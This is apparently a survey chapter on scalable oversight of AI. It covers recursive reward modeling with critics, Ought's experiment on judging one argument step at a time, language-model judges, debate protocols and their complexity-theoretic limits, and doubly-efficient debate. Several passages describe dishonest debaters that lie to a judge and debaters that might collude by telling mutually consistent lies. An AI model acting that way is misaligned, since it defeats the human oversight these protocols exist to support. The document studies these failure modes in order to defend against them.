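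### One model proposes a plan and another names its weakness

Recursive reward modeling can use a disagreement in a similar way. Leike and colleagues compare ordinary reward modeling to finding an *x* that satisfies a condition *φ*(*x*). The agent proposes *x*, and the user checks it, as with a written proof in NP. With a helper, the formula becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *φ*(*x*, *y*),

which means that some *x* passes the check whatever *y* is.

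Leike explains this formula with an example. One model, the planner, proposes a plan, *x*. Another model, the critic, names what it considers the plan's largest weakness, *y*. The person then decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. If the verdict is pass or fail, the planner wins if the plan passes, and otherwise the critic wins.

This is a two-move game in which the critic moves after seeing the plan. Like the opponent in the tree of 1,024 leaves, a critic that finds a flaw can point to it, so the person only has to check that part of the plan. This use of recursive reward modeling therefore fits the interactive model better than the static one. Each further level of helpers adds another alternation between "some" and "every" to the formula.

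The critic can also find omissions. If a user forgets to evaluate some aspect of an agent's work, the tree contains no report on that aspect for a random audit to pick. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

However, many helpers have no opponent. The user may reward an agent that summarizes the plot of a novel just for being accurate. Checking a random sample of such summaries is still an audit. Leike also notes that real judgments need not be pass or fail, so the game is a simplification.

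### Ought's test with human judges

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people can reliably judge a step of an argument when they see only that step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations. Another expert added quotations to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step, without the full review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely its conclusion was given the evidence. A tree passed only if all its steps passed.

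The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. They had 207 steps in total, and Ought collected an average of 7.5 judgments on each. Judges who saw only the main claims did no better than chance, getting 20 of 51 right. With the full trees, the judges passed 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. A simpler version, with quotations but no subclaims, reached 65%, and Ought found no clear difference between the two.

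These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. The best rule for full trees was very strict, passing a step only if almost all of its judges accepted it. Under a more moderate rule, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. In those nine trees, the judges had accepted every step, so a random audit using the same judgments would have missed the error no matter how many steps it covered.

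In eight of the nine trees, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. The expert who argued against the claim could use only quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

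Ought's employees wrote the claims and trees, and they chose claims that suited small trees. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The experiment shows that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it gives no reliable error rate for larger trees.

### Later tests with language models as judges

More recent work mostly uses language models as judges. In *FormalJudge* (2026), the models answer small yes-or-no questions about an AI agent's actions, and each question comes with only the relevant part of the record. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then combines the answers. This prevents logical mistakes in combining them, but a wrong answer or a missing question can still lead to a wrong verdict.

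Judging a given step and finding a bad one appear to be different skills. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests both on chains of reasoning in which one step does not follow. A DeepSeek model was best at judging whether a given step followed from the earlier ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini was best at locating the bad step in a whole chain. An audit needs the first skill, and a critic needs both. But the single-step test contained only bad steps, so a judge that rejected every step would have scored perfectly.

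Breaking a judgment into parts can also introduce new mistakes. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four language models judged claims for which the evidence conflicted. They could answer "conflicting" but often took a side. Three of the four took sides less often when they first broke the judgment into parts, but decomposition corrected only 42% to 55% of each model's unjustified verdicts. With decomposition, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, also wrongly answered "conflicting" in 20% of one-sided cases, up from 9%. For that model, decomposition removed 17 unjustified one-sided verdicts and added 11 unjustified verdicts of "conflicting".

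## Debate: an opponent leads the judge to the false step

A random audit often misses rare errors because the auditor doesn't know where to look. In a debate, an opposing model that wins by exposing an error points the judge to the step to check.

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in 2018 in which two models answer a question and then argue in short statements, up to a fixed limit, before a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning. After training, people can use a model's opening answer without running a debate.

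Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as the answer seemed obvious might have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport, or Alaska without knowing about expedited passports, so the debate should continue until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

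The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question that must be settled separately for each setting.

### From P to PSPACE, one statement at a time

To measure what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Which questions the judge can settle then depends on how many statements the debaters make.

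| Statements | The answer to question *q* is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A fixed number *n* | *n* alternating choices, starting with ∃ | ΣₙP, the *n*th level |
| Polynomially many | Alternating choices, as many as the question needs | PSPACE |

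In a debate with only one statement, the judge checks a written proof. A second statement lets Bob reply, so Alice's statement has to hold up against every possible reply, like the plan in Leike's example. Alice might write a formula of at most 50 symbols and claim that it is equivalent to a much longer one. If it isn't, Bob can name an input on which the two formulas differ, and the judge only has to evaluate both on that input.

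The proof for PSPACE uses quantified Boolean formulas, in which "some" (∃) or "every" (∀) introduces each true-or-false variable. Here is a small one, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* (*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ (*y* ∨ *z*) ∧ (¬*y* ∨ ¬*z*)

Alice claims that the formula is true and chooses values for the ∃ variables. Bob claims that it is false and chooses values for the ∀ variables. Alice starts by making *x* true, which satisfies the first bracket. The other two brackets together require *y* and *z* to differ, so after Bob chooses *y*, she gives *z* the opposite value. She wins whatever Bob does, which is what it means for the formula to be true. If she had made *x* false, Bob could have made the first bracket false by making *y* false.

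The order of the choices matters. If the formula began ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y*, Alice would have to choose *z* before Bob chose *y*. Bob could then give *y* the same value as *z*, which would make one of the last two brackets false, so this version of the formula is false. In both games, the judge only has to put three values into the formula and check whether it holds.

An algorithm can translate any problem in PSPACE into a quantified formula of polynomial size, so every such problem has a debate with polynomially many statements in which optimal play gives the right answer. Debate of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who wins by trying the lines of play one at a time and reusing the same memory for each.

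Long computations fit into short debates because each exchange can halve the part in dispute. Suppose Alice claims to know what a program's memory contains after a trillion steps. She states what it contained at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the run contains a mistake. Alice then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. In Hubinger's PSPACE construction for amplification, the same computation is a chain of a trillion questions.

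### How one path can stand for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues also use halving to count prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are from 0 to 7 and how many are from 8 to 15, and answers four and three. The four is correct, so Bob disputes the three. Alice splits the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims one prime in each of the pairs 12–13 and 14–15. Bob picks the second pair, Alice has to call either 14 or 15 prime, and the judge finds that it is not. The judge has only added Alice's counts and checked one number. With numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, Bob would need 100 choices.

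If Alice had correctly claimed six primes, she could have given the right count for every range, and Bob could only have led the judge to a number she had classified correctly. Suppose he ends at 13, which she correctly called prime. Checking 13 alone doesn't show whether she was right about the other 15 numbers, but Bob could have led the judge to any of them, and a mistake at any of them would have won him the debate. If he is capable and wants to win, the judge can infer that there is no mistake.

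The strength of this inference depends on how reliably the opponent finds errors. Suppose the judge thinks an argument contains an error with probability *p*, and the opponent would find it with probability *d*. If the debate ends at a sound step, the probability that there is an error somewhere falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

A judge who initially sees a 50% chance that the tree contains a false leaf should lower that estimate when the opponent doesn't point to one. The chance falls to 33% if the opponent finds half of all errors, 9% if it finds nine in ten, and 1% if it finds 99 in 100. If the tree has either no false leaves or exactly one among 1,024, checking one random leaf and finding it true would lower the chance only from 50% to 49.98%.

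The judge can also treat an opponent's failure to challenge a claim as evidence for it. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide which it is. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice falsely says that a pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes that it is green. The researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they only played the game informally.

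In her interview with Filan, Barnes distinguishes the argument tree, which contains the claims that support a conclusion, from the game tree, which contains everything the debaters could say at each turn. A debate follows one path through the game tree. The judge can draw a conclusion about the whole argument tree only if the rules allow the opponent to reach every claim in it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, the debaters walk down a circuit of AND and OR gates from its output to one of its inputs. An AND gate gives 0 if any of its inputs is 0, so the debater who claims 0 chooses such an input. An OR gate gives 1 if any of its inputs is 1, so the debater who claims 1 chooses one of those. For a circuit with ten levels and 1,024 inputs, the judge reads ten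 choices and one input, or 11 bits. No protocol could do much better, because a judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* positions. If all 1,024 inputs matter, ten bits are therefore too few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

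### What the inference assumes

The game has to be zero-sum, meaning one debater's loss is always the other's gain. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both are honest. But nobody can define honesty precisely in advance, so the models might collude by telling lies consistent with each other.

The debaters also need similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Copies of the same network can play both sides, although speaking first may still be an advantage or a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, or a handicap like the extra points that the second player gets in Go. Even equally able debaters may both miss a flaw. In OpenAI's later experiments with human debaters, some false arguments contained errors that neither side could find. The PSPACE proof avoids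 this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that later work on doubly-efficient debate drops.

Finally, one debater has to argue for the truth. The formula game ensures this, because one player claims that the formula is true and the other that it is false. In an open debate, both models may give the same answer. The rules allow this so that neither is forced to lie, but both could then give the same wrong answer. Irving and colleagues expect optimal play to rule that out, because either model could switch to the right answer and win. Their argument holds only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

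### Why the soundness promise differs from a classical proof's

A classical interactive proof has no opponent. Its soundness guarantee covers every possible prover, and the verifier's own random questions expose a lie. Debate belongs to a special kind of interactive proof with two competing provers. In *Short Quantum Games*, a yes-prover tries to make the verifier accept and a no-prover tries to make it reject. The definitions of completeness and soundness become symmetrical:

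- If the claim is true, some yes-prover can get the verifier to accept with high probability, whatever the no-prover does.
- If the claim is false, some no-prover can get the verifier to reject with high probability, whatever the yes-prover does.

Soundness now promises only that a successful opponent exists. Whether the actual opponent is that good depends on training.

Competing provers are older than AI debate. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to 1981 work by Chandra and others on alternating Turing machines, computers that alternate between "some" and "every" choices. In the 1990s, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers who talk to the verifier in private. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010), such proofs can handle exactly the problems in EXP.

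In AI debate, both models see every statement, and the judge can handle problems up to PSPACE, the same limit as with a single prover. But with an opponent, the judge doesn't need random coins or algebra, so the result still holds when the judge is a person whose judgments nobody can write as a formula.

### An early test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. The researchers had trained it on randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which belong to the digit rather than the black background. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing nonzero pixels, four or six in total. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

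The debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score the outcomes. In the main version, the liar had to name a digit at the start. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of these games. In another version, which was harder for the honest debater, the liar could change its claim during the game and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

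| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change digit | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Committing to a digit made a large difference because it left the honest debater fewer lies to guard against. The order of play also mattered. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when the liar went first, but only 51.0% when the liar went second.

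The successful lies mostly involved eights and nines, and debaters found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this, since an honest debater could have refuted a false claim of 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The critics in Ought's experiment faced a similar limit because they could use only quotations.

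The experiment shows that selective disclosure by opposing sides can help a weak judge. It is only weak evidence about natural-language debates, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and the judge never had to follow an argument.

### Does debate need a tree underneath?

The PSPACE proof depends on a tree that ends in claims the judge can check. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argues that debate could be useful without such a tree. Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easy ones. The essay led to a long exchange with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

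Shah distinguished a strong and a weak version of the idea. In the strong version, a person can split any question into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. Amplification needs the strong version because a person does the splitting. The weak version only requires that every correct answer have a tree in which a person can check each leaf and each step. Debate needs only the weak version, as long as the debaters can find the tree. Irving and colleagues make a similar comparison using the choice of a vacation destination. If a person can compare two destinations at a time, a debate can find the best of a thousand in two statements, because Bob only has to name a better place than Alice did. An amplification tree would need about ten levels of comparisons.

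Shah argued that an honest first player always wins given such a tree. The player states the answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent must dispute one of these, which moves the debate one level down, and the judge eventually confirms a true leaf. Demski replied that this works only if the rules force the opponent to dispute a specific claim. Suppose one player shows in small steps that 2 + 2 is 4. The other could ignore those steps and argue that 2 + 2 must be 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, then defend 2 + 3 = 6 in the same way, and so on without end. Shah preferred rules that make each side respond to the other's argument.

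Demski starts from a different assumption, that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would convince the judge it is bad. Bad defeaters have defeaters too. The judge evaluates each statement on its merits when it is made. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive refutation, loses two for being refuted, and may concede at any time. The purpose of longer debates is then to correct the judge's mistakes rather than to reach harder problems. In Demski's example, a person checking delivery routes approves any route that the AI describes as "peaceful", without looking at the distances. A second model can point this out. Demski claims only that this kind of debate could handle problems in NP, where the evidence for an answer is short.

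Shah replied that the assumption already implies the weak version of factored cognition, because the refutations of a claim, and the refutations of those, form a tree. One of Demski's two objections was that a correct answer may have no convincing argument. Plato may have eaten fish two days before he met Socrates, but no tree of claims could establish it now. Barnes gives a more practical example in her interview. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data, and a debate cannot check that without going through the data.

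Demski also objected that if a "bad" argument means one without a valid tree, the assumption that a single reply can expose every flaw is too strong, because it would make PSPACE equal to NP. In the prime-counting debate with numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, for example, Bob has no known short way to show that Alice's total is wrong. He has to make her commit to smaller and smaller counts, and his next choice depends on her last answer.

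Some arguments mislead even though no step is false. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation with random events whose outcomes Alice chooses. If she reports a hundred coin tosses that all came up heads, each toss is plausible and only the whole sequence is suspicious, so repeatedly halving the sequence would never lead to a false step. Making the random numbers part of the question would solve this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play that game.

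Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumption does not seem to imply factored cognition, and Demski conceded that his scoring rule helps only under odd conditions, in which debate would probably fail anyway. If honest arguments also have convincing refutations, the last speaker wins, and Shah argued that no scoring rule could then make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski still hoped that models would find misleading refutations harder to discover during training, but acknowledged that it would be hard to be confident of this.

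They also left open when a judge may trust an unchallenged claim. The PSPACE argument depends on this trust, because the judge cannot directly check claims about enormous computations. Demski objected that early in training the debaters do not yet challenge false claims reliably, so the judge would have to pretend to trust unchallenged claims. Another commenter answered that without such trust, debate would almost never give good answers to questions whose explanations are exponentially long. Demski proposed instead to train debaters first on arguments whose flaws a single reply can expose, then freeze them and let them help the next generation's judge, as in amplification.

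## What happens when the judge is a person and not a formula

The opponent in a debate may matter when some steps depend on a person's judgment, because the theorem about which problems debate can handle still holds in that case, while the corresponding theorem for a single prover fails. In the classical theory, which has no such steps, a single prover can handle exactly the same problems as debate.

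### How a random number replaces an opponent

IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning one untrusted prover. The theorem IP = PSPACE came as a surprise. Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Michael Sipser had conjectured that interactive proofs could not handle all of co-NP, the class of problems where a short written proof can establish a "no". In 1989 Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan refuted the conjecture with a new algebraic method, which Adi Shamir then extended to all of PSPACE.

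The method turns a formula into a polynomial. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. The polynomial gives the same result as the formula for zeros and ones, but it also has values for other numbers, such as *x* = 37. The verifier calculates in a finite field, such as the remainders after division by 101, where 102 counts as 1.

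For example, "*x* or *y*" is true for three of its four assignments, so the polynomial's values at all four add up to 3. A dishonest prover claims the sum is 4.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in *x* that should give the sum over both values of *y*. The correct one is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To match the false total, the prover has to send a different one, such as 2*x* + 1.
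2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 37. The prover's polynomial gives 75, while the correct one gives 38. The prover now has to defend 75 as the sum over *y* when *x* is 37.
3. The prover sends a polynomial in *y*. The correct one is 37 − 36*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 38, so the prover sends 37 + *y*, whose values add up to 75.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 50, and the prover's polynomial gives 87. The verifier puts 37 and 50 into *x* + *y* − *xy*, gets 55, and rejects the claim.

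The lie can survive a round only if the false and correct polynomials agree at the random number. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round and about 2% in total. Longer formulas need one round per variable. With 100 variables, a degree of at most 10 in each, and a field of about a billion numbers, the chance that a false total passes is at most about one in a million, even though the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

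To reach PSPACE, the prover and verifier apply the same method to quantified formulas. "Every" becomes the product of the values at 0 and 1, "some" combines them by the rule for "or", and extra steps keep the degree low. In a debate, Bob has to find where Alice's claim fails, but a verifier with a single prover can pick a point at random because a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere.

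### The question a person cannot answer

In the last step, the verifier has to evaluate the formula's polynomial at *x* = 37 and *y* = 50. We could replace the formula "*x* or *y*" with a person's judgment of whether a contract is fair, where *x* is 1 if the contract includes a late-payment penalty and *y* is 1 if it includes a right to cancel. The person can judge all four possible contracts, but no contract has *x* = 37 and *y* = 50.

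The polynomial still has a value at that point. If the person rejects only contracts that have the penalty without the right to cancel, the polynomial is 1 − *x*(1 − *y*), and its value there is 97. If the person also rejected the contract with both clauses, the value would be 65. Changing any one of the four judgments changes the value, so the verifier has to ask for all four to calculate it. With 100 optional clauses, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ contracts to judge. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier could not check it.

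The PCP theorem fails for a similar reason, since the prover has to write the constraints explicitly and cannot do this with a person's judgment. In 1994 Fortnow proved that for some oracles, there are NP problems without any such proof system, even if the verifier may toss polynomially many coins and read *n*ᵏ bits of the proof, for any fixed *k*. His hard problem is to decide whether the oracle accepts at least one string of length *n*²ᵏ. If the oracle is a person, the problem might be to decide whether the person would approve at least one document of a certain length.

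The ordinary proof that a person would approve at least one document is such a document itself, which the verifier reads and asks the person about once. A verifier that reads only a few bits of a proof cannot do this. Suppose the documents are 100 bits long, and the verifier reads 10 bits of the proof and may ask the person 100 questions. The 10 bits can take 1,024 different values, so once the verifier has tossed its coins, it could ask about at most 102,400 of the 2¹⁰⁰ documents, whatever the prover writes. If the person approves no documents, the verifier has to reject the claim. If the person approves exactly one, the verifier will almost never ask about it, so it will usually reject the claim even though it is true.

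### One unread judgment can reverse the answer

A better encoding would not solve the problem in general. For example, a computation might output the exclusive-or of *T* yes-or-no judgments, which is 1 if the number of yeses is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any one judgment reverses the output. If a verifier accepts a true claim about the output without asking for judgment number 612, it can also be made to accept a false one. Had the person judged number 612 differently, the claim would be false, but a dishonest prover could send the same messages and the verifier would still accept. A verifier that never makes a mistake therefore has to ask for all *T* judgments.

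Letting the verifier make some mistakes helps only a little. To accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third of the time, it has to ask for each judgment with probability at least 1/3. If there are 2²⁰ judgments, or about a million, it has to ask for about 350,000 of them on average.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) used this argument in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* to show that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 when coin tosses decide all of the oracle's answers. An algorithm with polynomial memory can query the oracle on all 2ⁿ strings of length *n* and track whether the number of yes answers is odd, but a polynomial-time verifier can query only a tiny fraction of them.

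Chang and colleagues also showed that for almost every oracle, a single prover cannot even handle all of co-NP. Many claims in co-NP say that something never occurs, for example that none of a billion draft contracts has all thirty warning signs. A single prover may have no short way to establish such a claim, but a debate opponent can refute a false one by naming a draft that has all thirty. For almost every oracle, even multiple provers who cannot communicate can no longer handle all of NEXP.

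Limiting the prover's computing power does not help. Cryptographers have built succinct arguments, which let a verifier check a computation of *t* steps in time that grows only with a power of log *t*, as long as the prover's resources are limited. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that nothing comparable exists for computations that query a random oracle. If a computation makes *t* queries, the verifier's own queries must grow in proportion to *t*, even if it can exchange many messages with the prover. In the proof, the dishonest prover runs the honest prover's program but feeds it one reversed oracle answer, so it needs little more computing power than the honest prover.

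Few real tasks depend on an exclusive-or, but in many of them one small part can likewise change the whole answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of legal contracts and laws, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If a contract is acceptable only when all 1,000 of its clauses are sound, a verifier that skips even one clause cannot be sure the contract is acceptable. A prover can show that a contract is bad by pointing to the bad clause, but has no equally short way to show that it is good.

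### Why debate still works

A debate opponent can tell the judge which judgment the dishonest prover got wrong. For the exclusive-or of 2²⁰ judgments, Alice says whether each half contains an odd or even number of yeses, Bob disputes one of the halves, and they repeat this on the disputed half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single judgment, and the judge asks the person for it. A verifier with a single prover would need roughly 350,000 judgments.

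The general result still holds when the judge is a person. In the formula game behind debate's PSPACE theorem, the debaters only set variables to true or false, and a person can answer any question the formula contains when the judge evaluates it at the end. Conversely, an algorithm with polynomial memory can still work out who would win if it can ask the person the same questions. Debate therefore handles exactly the problems in PSPACE relative to every oracle, which means the theorem relativizes.

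Chang and colleagues also describe a protocol that shows how much the opponent contributes. It works like the halving debate about a program's memory, except that a coin tossed by the verifier, rather than Bob, decides which half to examine. It also works for every oracle, but the chance of catching a false claim may be very small. If the prover's claim is false, at least one half contains a mistake, so each toss picks a bad half with probability at least 1/2. A trillion steps take 40 tosses, so the verifier might catch a false claim only once in a trillion runs. At that rate, it would need about 760 billion runs for an even chance of catching it, while a debate with Bob needs only one run if he can find the mistake.

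*The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) gives a more general version of this comparison. If the second debater makes random statements, debate can handle exactly the same problems as a single prover, whatever the oracle. Relative to almost every oracle, these problems form a smaller class than PSPACE.

### When the judge reads only part of a debate

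The judge also has to read enough of the debate. Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Lund and Peter Shor showed that, without oracles, a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits from a suitably encoded debate, a result that resembles the PCP theorem. Russell and Sundaram found that this does not relativize. Relative to almost every oracle, a judge who may read at most *n*ᵏ bits of the debate, for some fixed *k*, cannot even decide every problem in NP. The reason, as in Fortnow's proof, is that the judge cannot ask the person about a long document after reading only a small part of it.

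Single-prover proofs and debates that the judge only samples have different strengths. A single prover can give the verifier a long document to read in full. In a sampled debate, the opponent can give a counterexample to a claim that something never occurs, if the counterexample is short enough for the judge to read.

These limits depend on how the judge may consult the oracle. Fortnow gives the example of checking a proof with many tiny tests, each with time to write only a few symbols. If a test has to write out its query to the oracle, it cannot query a long passage, and a basic theorem about such tests fails. If the test can instead mark where the passage begins and ends in the proof, the theorem holds for every oracle. Similarly, a human judge who could point to a document in the transcript would not have to copy it out, so the counting argument would no longer apply, though the judge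 would still have to read the document.

### Relativization as a test for AI safety

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute concludes that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reports. The requirement changes what a polynomial-time verifier needs:

| Class | If the whole computation is explicit | If the computation can consult any oracle |
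|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate with each other | Two competing provers who answer questions without seeing their earlier answers |

The last entry describes cross-examination, a later extension of debate. In both rows, the oracle version relies on a stronger assumption about the provers. The classical theorem for NEXP protects the verifier even if both provers agreed beforehand on a strategy to deceive it. The oracle version works only if the provers are real opponents and the honest one plays well.

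The team's rule is a heuristic, and relativizing is necessary but not sufficient. In the theory, the provers can query the same oracle as the judge. In training, this means the models have to predict what a person would say, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper. A theorem that holds for every oracle does not cover a model that predicts the person's answers badly and therefore challenges the wrong step.

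The rule also does not apply if the verifier is stronger than a person answering questions. *How to Avoid Debate* cites work on self-proving models, which Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and others introduced. These models learn to prove their answers to a verifier, but only for computations that already have interactive proofs. The verifier can be a program, so the proofs can use algebraic techniques that do not relativize.

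The impossibility results rule out an efficient single-prover protocol that works for every judge, but a protocol could still exploit some regularity in a particular kind of judge, such as humans. Proofs based on random oracles assume that knowing some of the answers gives the verifier no information about the others, but people's judgments are more regular than that.

### Oracles with algebraic structure

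Fortnow showed that one such regularity restores the classical theorem: IP = PSPACE holds again if the oracle also gives the values of its own polynomial extension. The verifier can then ask for the value at *x* = 37 and *y* = 50. *Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008) builds a general theory around oracles that come with a low-degree extension. Both IP = PSPACE and the classical theorem for NEXP remain true in that setting.

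The exclusive-or argument does not work against low-degree oracles, because it depends on changing one answer and leaving all the others alone, and two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. Barbara and colleagues note that cryptographers have built succinct arguments for random low-degree oracles, assuming the prover has limited computing power. It is an open question whether any could withstand a prover with unlimited computing power.

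*How to Avoid Debate* describes a protocol for low-degree oracles in which the verifier makes just one query, again assuming that the prover has limited computing power. The protocol could work with a fixed database. A database of about a million bits has 20-bit addresses, so a polynomial in 20 variables can represent all of it. However, the verifier needs a reliable source for the polynomial's values, and a single value can depend on all million entries. Someone could calculate these values for a stored database, but not for judgments that people have yet to make.

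Replacing the person with a trained model would make the whole computation explicit, so the classical theorem would apply. But the verifier could then check only what the model would have judged, and the model may differ from the person in the cases that matter. Another way around the impossibility results is to keep the person but require that the computation's output stay the same when a small fraction of the judgments change.

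## Doubly-efficient debate: a full transcript with one challenged step

Debate can handle all of PSPACE even with a human judge, but the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater in the 2018 game may have to work through an exponentially long computation, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* limits the honest debater to little more than the work of solving the problem directly, while leaving the dishonest debater's computing power unlimited. Its protocol combines static and interactive proofs by having one debater write out the whole computation as a static certificate and the other name the step that is wrong.

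### The protocol

The task is a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of determining whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Suppose this takes a million steps, each simple enough for a person to judge. Alice says caffeine helps, and Bob says it doesn't.

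1. Alice writes a transcript with the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it relies on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries. If the step calls for human judgment, the judge asks a person once. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Alice finishes the transcript before Bob chooses a step to challenge, so she cannot adapt it to his choice. Unlike a PCP, the transcript has no redundant encoding, and a false transcript may contain just one error.

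If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the entries it relies on. Bob can find one by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his transcript with hers. The first entry that differs must be wrong, because everything before it is correct. Later differences may not help him. For example, if Alice kept a flawed study, she may still have averaged the studies on her list correctly. Bob would lose if he challenged the average, so he has to challenge the decision to keep the study.

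If only one of the million steps is wrong, a single random check has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, while one check guided by a competent Bob always finds it. Even if Bob found the error in only one debate in a thousand, he would still be 1,000 times as likely as a random check to find it. Random checks work even if Bob colludes with Alice, but only when errors are common.

### What the theorem guarantees

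For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, where the logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in the computation. The judge needs at most one human judgment, however large *T* is. The judge's reading time grows with the length of the question put to the person, multiplied by log *T*.

These guarantees hold against an opponent with any amount of computing power. A dishonest Alice cannot reach a wrong answer without a wrong step, and Bob's search takes the same time however cleverly she chose that step. If the transcript is correct, a dishonest Bob has no wrong step to name. Irving and colleagues had treated the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, the theorem proves the claim for computations that break into steps a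 person can judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a version in which the judge reads everything the debaters say. This version uses the halving method, so for a million steps Alice describes the program's memory about 20 times. The judge's time grows with the memory size times log *T*. The best comparable proof with a single prover takes time that grows with the square of the memory size, and it relies on techniques that fail when the computation calls for human judgment.

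The protocol also covers tasks in which Alice has to propose a solution. For example, the researcher might ask her to design the caffeine study. She would write a plan and a justification, followed by a transcript of checking the justification and carrying out the plan. The bound on honest work doesn't count the work of finding the plan. If Bob wins, he has shown only that this plan or its execution has a flaw, and a better plan may exist.

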